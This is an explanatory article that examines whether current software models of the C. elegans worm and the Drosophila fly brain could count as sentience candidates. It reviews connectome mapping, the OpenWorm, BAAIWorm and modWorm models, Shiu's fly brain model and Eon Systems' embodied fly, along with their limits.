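# Whether worm and fly brain emulations already cross sentience thresholds

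## What do "emulation" and "sentience threshold" mean?

A brain emulation is a software model meant to reproduce how a particular nervous system works, neuron by neuron, as well as the behaviour it produces. Much of the work so far has been on two small animals: the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of both and used the maps to build working models, some of which steer simulated bodies. Opinion about the inner lives of such animals has also shifted. In 2024 many scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which says there is a realistic possibility that insects have conscious experience. Together, these developments raise the question of whether people already owe some caution to software modelled on a fly. The answer depends on several separate judgements, which the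 usual terms tend to blur together.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. In the textbook case, it adds up the inputs it receives from other cells and fires when its voltage reaches a set level, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a long fibre. The fibre ends at a synapse, the junction with another neuron. At a chemical synapse, the spike releases a messenger substance that makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). An electrical synapse, or gap junction, joins two cells directly, so current passes between them.

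A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it mathematically as a directed graph, which can be written as a large matrix. The entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and most entries are zero. If researchers know which neurons excite and which inhibit, they can add plus and minus signs to the entries.

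To make such a map, researchers stain the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice in an electron microscope and follow every cell from one picture to the next. The worm's map came first, in 1986. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), John White, Eileen Southgate and their colleagues in Cambridge traced the cells by hand, with coloured pens on large prints, and combined several animals into one map over about 15 years. The adult hermaphrodite, the sex that most researchers study, has exactly 302 neurons, and the male has 383. For the fly, software did the first tracing and people spent years correcting it. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published a map of the complete brain of an adult female in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. In September 2026, Google's Januszewski and Jain announced a map of the male in *A connectomics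 milestone*, which also includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. The worm's synapse counts below come from the dataset used in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, hermaphrodite, whole nervous system | 302 | 6,393 chemical, 890 electrical | *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* |
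| Fruit fly, early larva | about 3,000 | about 500,000 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Fruit fly, adult female, brain only | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Fruit fly, adult male, brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | 125 million | Januszewski and Jain |
| Human brain, for scale (not mapped) | 86 billion | | Januszewski and Jain |

The worm has roughly 300 neurons, and the fly's brain has roughly 140,000. The worm's figure covers the entire animal, while the fly's excludes the nerve cord, which organises the insect's leg movements. Descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord.

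### A map, a model and an emulation

News reports run these three things together. Tom's Hardware reported, under the headline *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, that software engineers "immediately make it run Doom", but a wiring diagram cannot play a video game. In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems connected a model of the fly brain to a virtual body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder covered the announcement under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*.

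A connectome is a static map of neural wiring, made from the tissue of dead animals. To simulate activity with it, a modeller has to add rules for how each neuron behaves and decide how strongly each synapse acts. The usual choice for the neurons is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a simple cell that sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. Mineault points out that the map gives the number of synapses between two cells but not the strength or delay of each one, nor the electrical properties of the cells themselves. Modellers guess these values, borrow them from earlier experiments or adjust them until the output looks right. The result is a connectome-based model, in which the wiring comes from an animal but much of the rest may not. If the modeller links it to a simulated or robotic body, so that its outputs change its inputs, it becomes an embodied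 model.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Birch (2024) writes that in computing, to emulate a system is to reproduce all of its functionality inside another one, as when a Windows PC runs software that behaves as a Nintendo GameBoy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes this more precise with a distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or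 report that it was missing.

That definition leaves open what "some chosen level" should be, and nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues list several things that may matter, including gap junctions, the non-neuronal cells called glia, changes in synapses with experience, and neuromodulation, which is chemical signalling (by dopamine, for example) that changes how whole circuits respond. They treat faithfulness separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still predict the living brain badly. They apply the phrase "whole brain" to any model that includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons, even if it represents every one of them crudely.

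How close a copy must be also depends on its purpose. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes this point in criticising the Eon announcement. Reproducing the right behaviour is enough for some purposes, but the foundation argues that the internal activity must also correspond if one cares about memory or about whether anything feels good or bad to the system.

### Sentience

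Birch calls a being sentient if it can have valenced experiences, such as pain or pleasure. A creature has experiences if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is for a child chasing a ball but not for the ball. An experience is valenced if it feels good or bad. Weir's *What It's Like To Be A Worm* gives toothache and nausea as examples of negative valence. The sight of a brick wall may have no valence.

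A creature could in principle be conscious without being sentient in Birch's sense. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated, for example, that the earliest nervous systems produced a kind of experiential white noise, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The distinction matters for reading the New York Declaration, whose signatories spoke of conscious experience, the broader notion. Pain also differs from nociception, the detection of damage by specialised receptors, which can trigger a reflex whether or not the animal feels anything.

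Sentience is also distinct from intelligence. It does not require language, reasoning or the ability to reflect on one's own experiences, though clever animals have more ways of showing what they feel. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that produces a podcast, Birch illustrated this by contrasting the octopus with the snail, and added that he does not think intelligence puts a being in a higher tier of moral standing. People readily suspect that a chatbot has feelings because it talks. A faithful emulation of an insect would not talk or solve impressive problems, so people could easily dismiss its possible sentience, but Birch thinks it might have a stronger claim to sentience than the chatbot.

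### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

No test settles whether another creature is sentient, so Birch asks instead whether it is a **sentience candidate**, which present evidence can answer. To make a being a candidate, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting that being. It must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

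To meet this bar, there must be positive evidence of sentience, but the evidence need not make sentience likely. Being unable to rule sentience out is not enough, because at the present state of knowledge that test would exclude nothing. Birch accepts that "irresponsible to ignore" contains a value judgement. Two people could agree on every experiment and still disagree about whether a being qualifies, if they disagree about how much risk a responsible person may disregard.

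An **investigation priority** is an animal that does not qualify as a sentience candidate but plausibly could with further research, and that human activity affects in ways that might call for precautions if it did. Birch uses this category because he will not loosen the criteria for candidates when an animal is poorly studied. When scientists know too little to say what would harm an animal, any precaution is a guess, so he thinks they should study it urgently. He counts adult insects, including flies, as candidates, and nematode worms and insect larvae as investigation priorities.

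Candidacy obliges people to ask which precautions would be proportionate, meaning adequate to the risk and no more restrictive than it justifies. It does not bring rights or an automatic ban on anything.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

When somebody says that an animal or a model has crossed a sentience threshold, they may mean any of three things.

The threshold just described is evidential, meaning a being crosses it when the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility. Birch's definition doesn't set a numerical cutoff.

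A numerical threshold is a minimum probability of sentience, above which a being's interests count. Its advantage is that it allows calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fly has a 20 per cent chance of being sentient, and that if it is, a perfect copy has a 30 per cent chance of being sentient too. Ignoring the chance that the copy is sentient when the fly is not, the copy's probability is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. A minimum of 5 per cent would then admit both fly and copy, and a minimum of 10 per cent would admit only the fly. The evidential version gives no such clear answer. Some will see this as a weakness, and others as honesty about how hard it would be to justify figures like 20 or 30 per cent.

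A biological threshold is a line around a species or a class of animal. Weir gives the example of British law, which recognises octopuses and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters and their relatives) as sentient and requires ministers to consider their welfare when making policy. Legislators draw such lines partly on evidence, but once a line exists, membership decides whether an animal is covered. That makes the threshold simple to apply to animals, but a computer model belongs to no species, so it cannot cross a biological threshold however exactly it reproduces an animal that has. Someone who says that precautions should begin with the first emulated vertebrate is extending a biological line to cover copies, and that extension needs its own argument.

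### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that existing models already fall under some rule runs as follows.

1. The animal is a sentience candidate.
2. An accurate copy of a sentience candidate is itself a sentience candidate.
3. An existing model is an accurate enough copy of the animal.
4. Some rule applies to sentience candidates, including artificial ones.

If all four hold, the rule applies to the model now. The argument is valid only if "accurate" means the same thing in the second premise (the parity claim) and the third. Birch would treat a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect as a candidate if it produced the same behavioural profile that made the insect one. The Carboncopies Foundation also requires matching internal dynamics. A stricter standard makes the parity claim easier to believe but the third premise harder to satisfy.

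Each premise can fail while the others hold. The first fails for the worm if nematodes are only investigation priorities, not sentience candidates. In that case, Birch concludes, even a flawless digital worm would not be a candidate.

The parity claim is false if experience needs living tissue. Its main support is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for experience, whatever the material. But a person can accept the claim without being convinced of functionalism, because the claim is only that an accurate copy is a candidate for sentience. An opponent has to show that sentience in such a copy is not a realistic possibility, which is harder than showing that nobody has proved the copy sentient.

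The dispute over the third premise is about neuroscience and engineering. Flies and perfect copies of them might be candidates even if every current model leaves out too much to be one. The fourth premise is a question of law and policy, because a rule may cover only animals or may exist only as a proposal.

Even if one of this argument's premises is false, some rule might still apply. A model could show signs of sentience itself, regardless of how accurately it copies a fly. A rule could also cover work that hasn't yet produced a sentience candidate. Birch proposes a licensing scheme for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing artificial sentience candidates, and under such a rule a developer might need a licence well before any copy was accurate.

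## How much of the worm has been reproduced in software?

The worm is the easiest test of whether anyone has copied a nervous system accurately, because its nervous system is tiny and modellers have been trying to turn the 1986 map into a working animal for more than 25 years. Several simulated worms now crawl, but none does most of what a living worm does. Computing power is not the obstacle, since ordinary consumer hardware can run a model of this size, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

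In an early attempt around 2004, a group at Hiroshima University built a simulated worm that backed away when poked on the head. The group knew which neurons were connected but not how strongly, so it used a machine-learning algorithm to find connection strengths that produced this response. Later projects have all needed some way to set the unknown connection strengths.

### OpenWorm

According to OpenWorm's history, the project grew out of a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the software engineer Giovanni Idili resolved to simulate the whole worm brain. He and a few others started work in 2011, and in 2014 they raised $121,000 on Kickstarter. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) write in *OpenWorm* that the project aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The project has therefore simulated the body as well as the neurons.

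The simulation relies mainly on two programs, c302 and Sibernetic. The neural network is generated by c302, which calculates each neuron's voltage from the currents flowing through channels in the cell membrane. This is more detailed than the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Because most worm neurons are not thought to spike, the synapses are graded, meaning that the signal grows smoothly with voltage. Sibernetic represents the body and the surrounding fluid as about 100,000 particles. Activity in the motor neurons raises the calcium level in 95 simulated muscles, which contract and bend the body.

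As of OpenWorm's February roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026), all 302 neurons in its simulated worm are identical, although the project divides the real ones into 128 classes. Their four types of ion channel are based on measurements from muscle. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot sense touch or its own posture. OpenWorm planned to add distinct neuron types, touch, and chemical signalling between neurons in later phases, some of them by the end of 2026.

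OpenWorm also reports that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency fall within 15 per cent of a living worm's. That figure is hard to assess. The roadmap describes simulations lasting 15 milliseconds, and a crawling worm takes about two seconds to pass one wave down its body, so such a run covers less than a hundredth of a cycle. The figure may come from longer runs in the project's 2018 papers, but the same roadmap lists the software for comparing simulated and real movement as broken.

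### The Lego robot

OpenWorm's best-known product is a Lego Mindstorms robot into which Timothy Busbice, one of the project's founders, put a simulated worm network in 2014. Smithsonian Magazine reported that a sonar sensor replaced the worm's nose neurons, and that the motor neurons along the two sides of the body drove the robot's left and right motors. Stimulating the nose stopped the robot, touching its front sensor made it move back, and touching its rear sensor or stimulating its food sensor made it move forward. Engadget's *Lego car becomes an avatar for a worm* (2014) adds that a whistle served as food, and that deleting particular simulated neurons changed the robot's behaviour in the same way that removing those neurons changes a live worm's.

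Nobody had programmed the robot's responses one by one, and BioCoder's *The Robotic Worm* (2014) presented them as proof that wiring alone can produce behaviour, "at least for simpler animals". They are much weaker evidence than that. A car with two motors can only go forward, go back, turn or stop, so it has few ways to behave unlike a worm. The builder also chose which sensor stood for which neuron and how muscle activity became wheel speed. The press accounts give no measurements to compare with those of real worms. Still, the robot suggests that the wiring carries some information about which sensation leads to which movement.

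### BAAIWorm

The most detailed worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in Beijing published in December 2024. It divides each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and gives them 14 types of ion channel. A signal therefore takes time to travel along a simulated fibre and can weaken on the way. The body is a three-dimensional mesh with 96 muscles, lying in simulated fluid.

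Unlike OpenWorm, BAAIWorm models the feedback between brain and body. The simulated worm senses the concentration of food around it, which changes the activity of its neurons. The neurons drive the muscles, and the resulting movement changes the concentration the worm senses. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, reports that the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target, a behaviour biologists had already observed in living worms.

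Accounts of the model's size differ. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, where Ma works, describes a network of all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136, which is 45 per cent of the worm's neurons and half the share they require to call a model "whole brain". They say the model still needs to be expanded to the full nervous system.

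The team compared BAAIWorm with real worms at three levels:

- **Single cells.** They checked five neurons against patch-clamp recordings, in which an electrode measures the current through one cell. They gave the other neurons parameters according to their functional group.
- **The network.** They adjusted the connections until pairs of simulated neurons rose and fell together roughly as pairs do in recordings of living worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, which means a typical miss of about 0.28 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Because the team had tuned the model to match such recordings, this is a measure of fit more than a successful prediction.
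- **Behaviour.** They tested the zigzag approach to food and no other behaviour.

Removing the synapses, the gap junctions or the fine branches of the neurons from the simulated network disrupted the activity of the whole network and impaired forward movement, so the crawling does depend on the simulated brain. But the tuning did not strictly match each synapse to the neurotransmitter that the real neuron releases, so a connection that excites in the model may inhibit in the animal.

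### Worm models since 2025

Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025) describe a broader model, modWorm, in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*. It includes 279 neurons, nearly all of those outside the feeding organ, and feeds the bending of the body back to the neurons, as a worm's sense of its own posture does. The team deliberately did not tune individual neurons or synapses to produce any behaviour. Even so, injecting a constant current into certain neurons makes the simulated worm crawl forward or backward, and a well-timed second stimulus makes it turn or perform an avoidance response. Deleting neurons reproduced some of the changes in touch response that biologists had seen after destroying the same cells in living worms.

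In another test, Kim and colleagues pushed the simulated body directly with a travelling wave of force, and its postures differed from a real worm's by about 20 per cent. They then calculated the neural activity that such a force would cause and used it to drive the body. When the wave repeated about every two seconds, the error fell to 4.6 per cent for forward crawling and 3.6 per cent for backward crawling, within the range of living worms.

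modWorm gives up some detail in return. Its neurons are far simpler than BAAIWorm's, its body is a flat rod moving in two dimensions, and its behaviour mostly begins when an experimenter injects current into chosen cells. It does not find food by smell. BAAIWorm does one thing with a detailed partial brain, and modWorm does several with a coarse and nearly complete one.

Other recent work is narrower. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control the direction of crawling, using the activity of over 100 others as input. Fitted to recordings of living worms, the model reproduces their seemingly random switches between crawling forward and reversing. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) runs simulated worm neurons on a chip designed to imitate nerve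 cells, which addresses speed and energy use more than missing biology.

### Why a complete map has not produced a complete worm

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of how well the worm's wiring predicts its neural responses. The researchers used worms genetically engineered so that a pulse of light would activate a neuron and active neurons would glow. They activated neurons one at a time, once every 30 seconds, and watched which others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then built a model from the wiring diagram, stimulated the same neurons in it, and compared its responses with those of the worms.

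Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other, and pairs that the model predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more. Overall, though, the predictions were poor. Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and these scored below 0, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Many directly connected neurons showed no detectable influence on each other, and some pairs with almost no predicted link responded strongly.

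One reason is that modellers have to guess each connection's strength and sign. They usually judge strength by the number of synapses and infer the sign from the genes that each cell expresses. Both guesses can be wrong. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide (a small protein-like messenger). When Randi and colleagues chose the best possible strengths and signs for every connection on the map, the predictions improved but were still poor.

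The team suspected that some signals were bypassing the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides and other messengers that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons do not touch. When the team repeated the experiment on mutants that release far less of these messengers, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still badly. Some of the drifting signals acted in under a second, so modellers cannot treat them all as slow background. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation includes any of them.

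The experiment was limited because the worms could not move and were less active than normal ones even when free to move. Some of the disagreement may also come from the simplified neurons in the comparison model. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better reading of the 1986 map would be enough.

Neuromodulation also makes the worm harder to reproduce. Atanas and colleagues recorded more than 60 freely moving worms for *Brain wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023) and found that in about 30 per cent of neurons, the relationship between activity and behaviour changes with the animal's state. In April 2026 MIT News reported a study that followed over 100 neurons while worms steered towards or away from odours. The study found that one modulator, tyramine, coordinates the whole sequence from smell to movement.

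Learning causes longer-lasting changes. A worm that has encountered a smell together with food will later seek out that smell. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, learning alters both the strength of synapses and the voltage at which a neuron responds, and a fixed map doesn't capture either change. The Lego robot, for example, could not form new connections.

There is also no single wiring diagram to copy. The 1986 diagram combined three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Zanichelli and colleagues cite later work in which as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age. All those worms showed typical worm behaviour, so either many of the differences do not matter or other properties compensate for them, but nobody yet knows which.

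### A neuron that does two jobs

Even a model with the right strength and sign for every connection could still fail by treating each neuron as a single unit. In *Against Complacency*, a chapter of *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch gives the example of RIA, an interneuron (a neuron that links other neurons) that helps the worm steer by smell. The worm has one on each side.

A crawling worm lies on its side and swings its head alternately towards its back and its belly. *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Ouellette, Desrochers and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation of how it steers.

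1. When the head bends towards the back, calcium rises in one stretch of RIA's axon, its long output fibre. When the head bends towards the belly, calcium rises in a different stretch. Motor neurons in the head trigger both signals.
2. Information about smell enters at a third place, where the axon forms a loop. If an attractive odour weakens, calcium rises along the whole axon. If the odour appears, calcium falls.
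3. The two signals add up. If the odour weakens while the head is bent towards the back, the "back" stretch receives both signals and ends up with the most calcium.
4. RIA restrains the motor neurons that bend the head, and each stretch acts on its own side. The stronger restraint now falls on bending towards the back, so the head swings towards the belly, where the odour was stronger.

To test RIA's part in this, the team held worms by the middle of the body and ran an odour past one side of the head and plain liquid past the other. Normal worms kept their heads towards the odour. Worms whose RIA neurons could not release their messenger showed no preference, and neither did worms given a drug that blocks the signals from the motor neurons. The adding-up in steps 3 and 4 is the team's model of how RIA works, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explain all their observations.

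The standard model neuron has a single voltage, so it cannot have different values for the back and the belly. A network of these neurons would lack this mechanism even if every connection were correct. BAAIWorm's subdivided neurons could represent it in principle. But whole-brain recordings, such as those by Randi and colleagues, usually give one signal per neuron, so matching them would not show whether the two stretches of axon behave differently.

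Watching where the worm goes might not reveal the gap either. Worms without RIA can still find the source of an odour with a second strategy, which is to crawl and turn at random but turn less often when the smell is getting stronger. A simulated worm that reaches its food may therefore reproduce only one of the animal's two methods, or neither, in which case it would be a simulation of the worm's steering and not an emulation.

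### What remains to be measured

Zanichelli and colleagues find that no one has recorded 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once. The best recordings in moving animals cover about 150 neurons in the head for 16 minutes, at fewer than two images a second. Patch-clamp recording is far more precise, but it captures only one or a few cells at a time in a dissected, motionless worm. As a result, most neurons lack measured electrical properties, and modellers fill in values from similar cells or other species. Data on wiring, activity and chemistry also usually come from different animals.

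One group has tried to do without the missing details by training artificial neural networks on recordings of 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and even then the model would have no body or senses.

### Which behaviours exist in software

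At least one model has reproduced each of these, with the limits described above:

- crawling forward (OpenWorm, BAAIWorm and modWorm)
- crawling backward, turning, and avoidance, in response to injected stimuli (modWorm)
- zigzagging towards food (BAAIWorm)
- backing away from a poke on the head (the Hiroshima model)
- switching at random between forward and reverse, as neural activity without a simulated body (the 2025 model of about 15 neurons)

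OpenWorm, BAAIWorm and modWorm have not reproduced these:

- learning to seek or avoid a smell
- finding a preferred temperature
- searching nearby and then farther away when food disappears
- alternating between roaming and staying in one place to feed
- sleeping, or resting after a full meal
- swallowing food, laying eggs and defecating
- a male's search for a mate

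## How much of the fly has been reproduced in software?

A model built from the worm's wiring diagram predicted the worm's neural responses worse than a constant prediction would have. Fly models have done better, at least for some circuits. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated a whole fly brain from its wiring, adjusted one number, and correctly predicted the results of several experiments before running them. Other groups have since attached the same kind of model to a nerve cord and a body, and one company says it has uploaded a fly. It is hard to tell how much of each simulated fly's behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from the engineering around it.

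### The wiring maps

Shiu's team worked from FlyWire, the 2024 map of an adult female fly's brain. Dorkenwald and colleagues realigned electron microscope images of that brain, which an earlier team had released, and set up an online system where many people could correct the software's tracing at once. Fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they were studying, and teams in Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest, helped by volunteers. The corrections took an estimated 33 person-years. Another round of corrections on 826 finished neurons changed very little.

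The map is less complete for synapses than for cells. Software found about 130 million synapses in the pictures, but the published wiring includes only those that join two identified neurons, which is fewer than half. The receiving side of a synapse usually sits on a fine twig, and 55 per cent of the receiving sites have not been matched to an identified neuron. The map has no electrical synapses, because the pictures are not sharp enough to show them. Each neuron's chemical messenger is predicted statistically from how its synapses look, and the mapmakers assume that a neuron releases only one, although some fly neurons release several.

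FlyWire also stops at the neck, so it contains 1,303 descending neurons but not the nerve cord circuits they act on. Two newer maps each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single animal. BANC comes from a female, and MaleCNS, which Google announced in September 2026, comes from a male. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reports 155,858 neurons and 41.8 million synapses in BANC, about a third as many synapses as in MaleCNS.

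Much of that threefold gap in synapses probably comes from differences in how each team detected them. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that a Kenyon cell, a type of neuron involved in learning smells, has about 37 outgoing links on average in BANC and about 200 in an earlier brain map. Such differences carry over into models that base the strength of a connection on its synapse count. Muñoz Arias had to make each synapse a third weaker in the male network than in the female one to keep the male network's activity selective.

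### From a map to a model brain

Shiu and colleagues gave all of their 127,400 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Two quantities describe a neuron at any moment: its voltage *v*, and the input *g* still acting on it, also in millivolts. Between spikes they follow two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*ᵣₑₛₜ)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Input pushes a simulated neuron's voltage up while a leak pulls it back towards rest, and the input itself dies away. After a spike, the neuron returns to its resting voltage and briefly does not respond to further input.

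| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, and voltage just after a spike | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Time constant of the voltage, *T* (membrane resistance × capacitance) | 20 ms |
| Time constant of the input, *τ* | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect on the next neuron | 1.8 ms |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Effect of one synapse on *g* | 0.275 mV |

When a neuron fires, the model uses the connectome to find the neurons it contacts and changes *g* in each by 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two. The change is positive if the firing neuron's predicted neurotransmitter is excitatory, such as acetylcholine, and negative if it is GABA or glutamate.

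Earlier fly models and recordings supplied every constant except the 0.275 mV. According to Minnick and colleagues, Shiu's team chose that value so that sugar-sensing neurons would drive the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Minnick and colleagues also report that the results held when Shiu's team changed the value by 30 per cent. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, and its predictions about other cells and tastes are better evidence of its accuracy.

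**How many synapses make a neuron fire?** Suppose a neuron is at rest and *n* excitatory synapses all act on it at the same instant, so that *g* jumps to 0.275*n* millivolts. The voltage has to climb 7 mV, from −52 to −45. Dividing 7 by 0.275 suggests that 26 synapses would do it, but that ignores the leak and the fading of the input. Solving the two equations gives the rise in voltage after *t* milliseconds:

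rise = 0.275*n* × (e^(−*t*/20) − e^(−*t*/5)) / 3

The voltage rise peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 15.75 per cent of the initial jump in *g*. Each synapse therefore contributes about 0.043 mV at the peak, and the neuron needs 162 synapses to fire. Minnick and colleagues also give a figure of roughly 160.

Connections in the fly brain typically have fewer than ten synapses, so at least 17 ordinary input neurons would have to fire almost together to make a resting neuron fire. With sustained input, fewer synapses are needed. If every input neuron fires 100 times a second, each synapse raises *g* by about 0.14 mV on average, and about 51 synapses are enough to bring the voltage to the threshold.

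Every neuron in the model has a baseline firing rate of zero, so none fire until the experimenter activates some of them. Inhibition therefore has no effect on a neuron that is already silent. In living flies, for example, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it does nothing. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron, which normally holds the feeding circuit back. In the model, that neuron is never active, so silencing it has no effect.

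### The feeding and grooming tests

A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the proboscis's largest segment, so Shiu and colleagues used MN9's firing as the measure of feeding in their model. When they drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in 1 run out of 100.

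Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could make MN9 fire. Living flies need five of the ten for a normal response. For three of those five, silencing the cell type in the model cut MN9's firing by more than a fifth. Usnea, one of the other two, matters a great deal in living flies but hardly at all in the model, probably because it signals with a neuropeptide and the model doesn't include any. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies responded as if the whole cell type were silent.

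The most impressive result concerned taste neurons labelled by a receptor called Ir94e, which biologists had thought attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 unless the sugar signal was strong. When the team used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water and about as often as usual to strong sugar water. Fitting the 0.275 mV parameter to the sugar response could hardly have produced this match.

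To see whether the model worked outside feeding, the team tested it on grooming. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae make it brush the antennae with its front legs. Driving 147 of these neurons in the model activated the types of neuron that biologists had already linked to antennal grooming. The team also tested two groups of touch neurons that connect directly to one of those grooming neurons, with 103 and 78 synapses. Only the first group strongly excited the grooming neuron in the model, and recordings from living flies showed the same. In the model, the second group also excites inhibitory neurons, which cancel that group's direct effect.

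The team could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent were correct. The often-quoted figure of 95 per cent probably comes from the largest single test, in which the team activated 106 cell types one at a time and watched whether the rostrum lifted. The model was right about 101 of them. It predicted that 11 would lift the rostrum, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 did.

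Most cell types have no effect on the rostrum, though, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. Of the 14 cell types that did lift the rostrum, Shiu's model identified 10. Its predictions outside this test were right 84 per cent of the time. These are good results for a model with one adjustable number, but they measure only whether particular neurons take part in two reflex-like behaviours. Nobody has measured how closely the model's whole-brain activity matches a living fly's, and the team warns that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

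### Eon's embodied fly

Philip Shiu now works at Eon Systems, and the company's simulated fly uses his model as its brain. The company's video shows the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean off virtual dust, walking on and starting to eat. The best guide to how it works is Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from 10 March. The simulation repeats the same cycle:

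1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a handful of output neurons. Two pairs, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, aDN1 triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn those signals into joint movements, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds. Its new position changes what the sensory neurons receive.

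Eon concedes that 15 milliseconds between updates may be too slow for some behaviours. In the model, a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, so it can pass through several neurons before the brain receives new input from the body.

Existing controllers, rather than the simulated brain, move the legs. Engineers had trained them for the body model, NeuroMechFly, to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the engine in a fly is the nerve cord, which contains a large share of the animal's neurons, and Eon has replaced it with these controllers. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how fast a sensory neuron fires for a given stimulus and how sharply the body turns for a given signal from DNa02.

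Vision contributes even less. Eon runs a separate published model of the fly's motion-detecting pathway and feeds its activity into the brain model, but calls the result "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Looming objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the simulated body has no escape behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so Eon's fly, unlike a living one, reacts to sugar the same way whether it has just eaten or is starving.

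Eon disclosed nearly all of these limits in its post, but the earlier publicity gave a very different impression. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agrees that the result is not a full copy of a fly and suggests calling it a "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead. He also says the company partly wanted to convey that such work is exciting and no longer science fiction. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told the magazine that a random network joined to NeuroMechFly in this way might also produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough to show whether its model was better.

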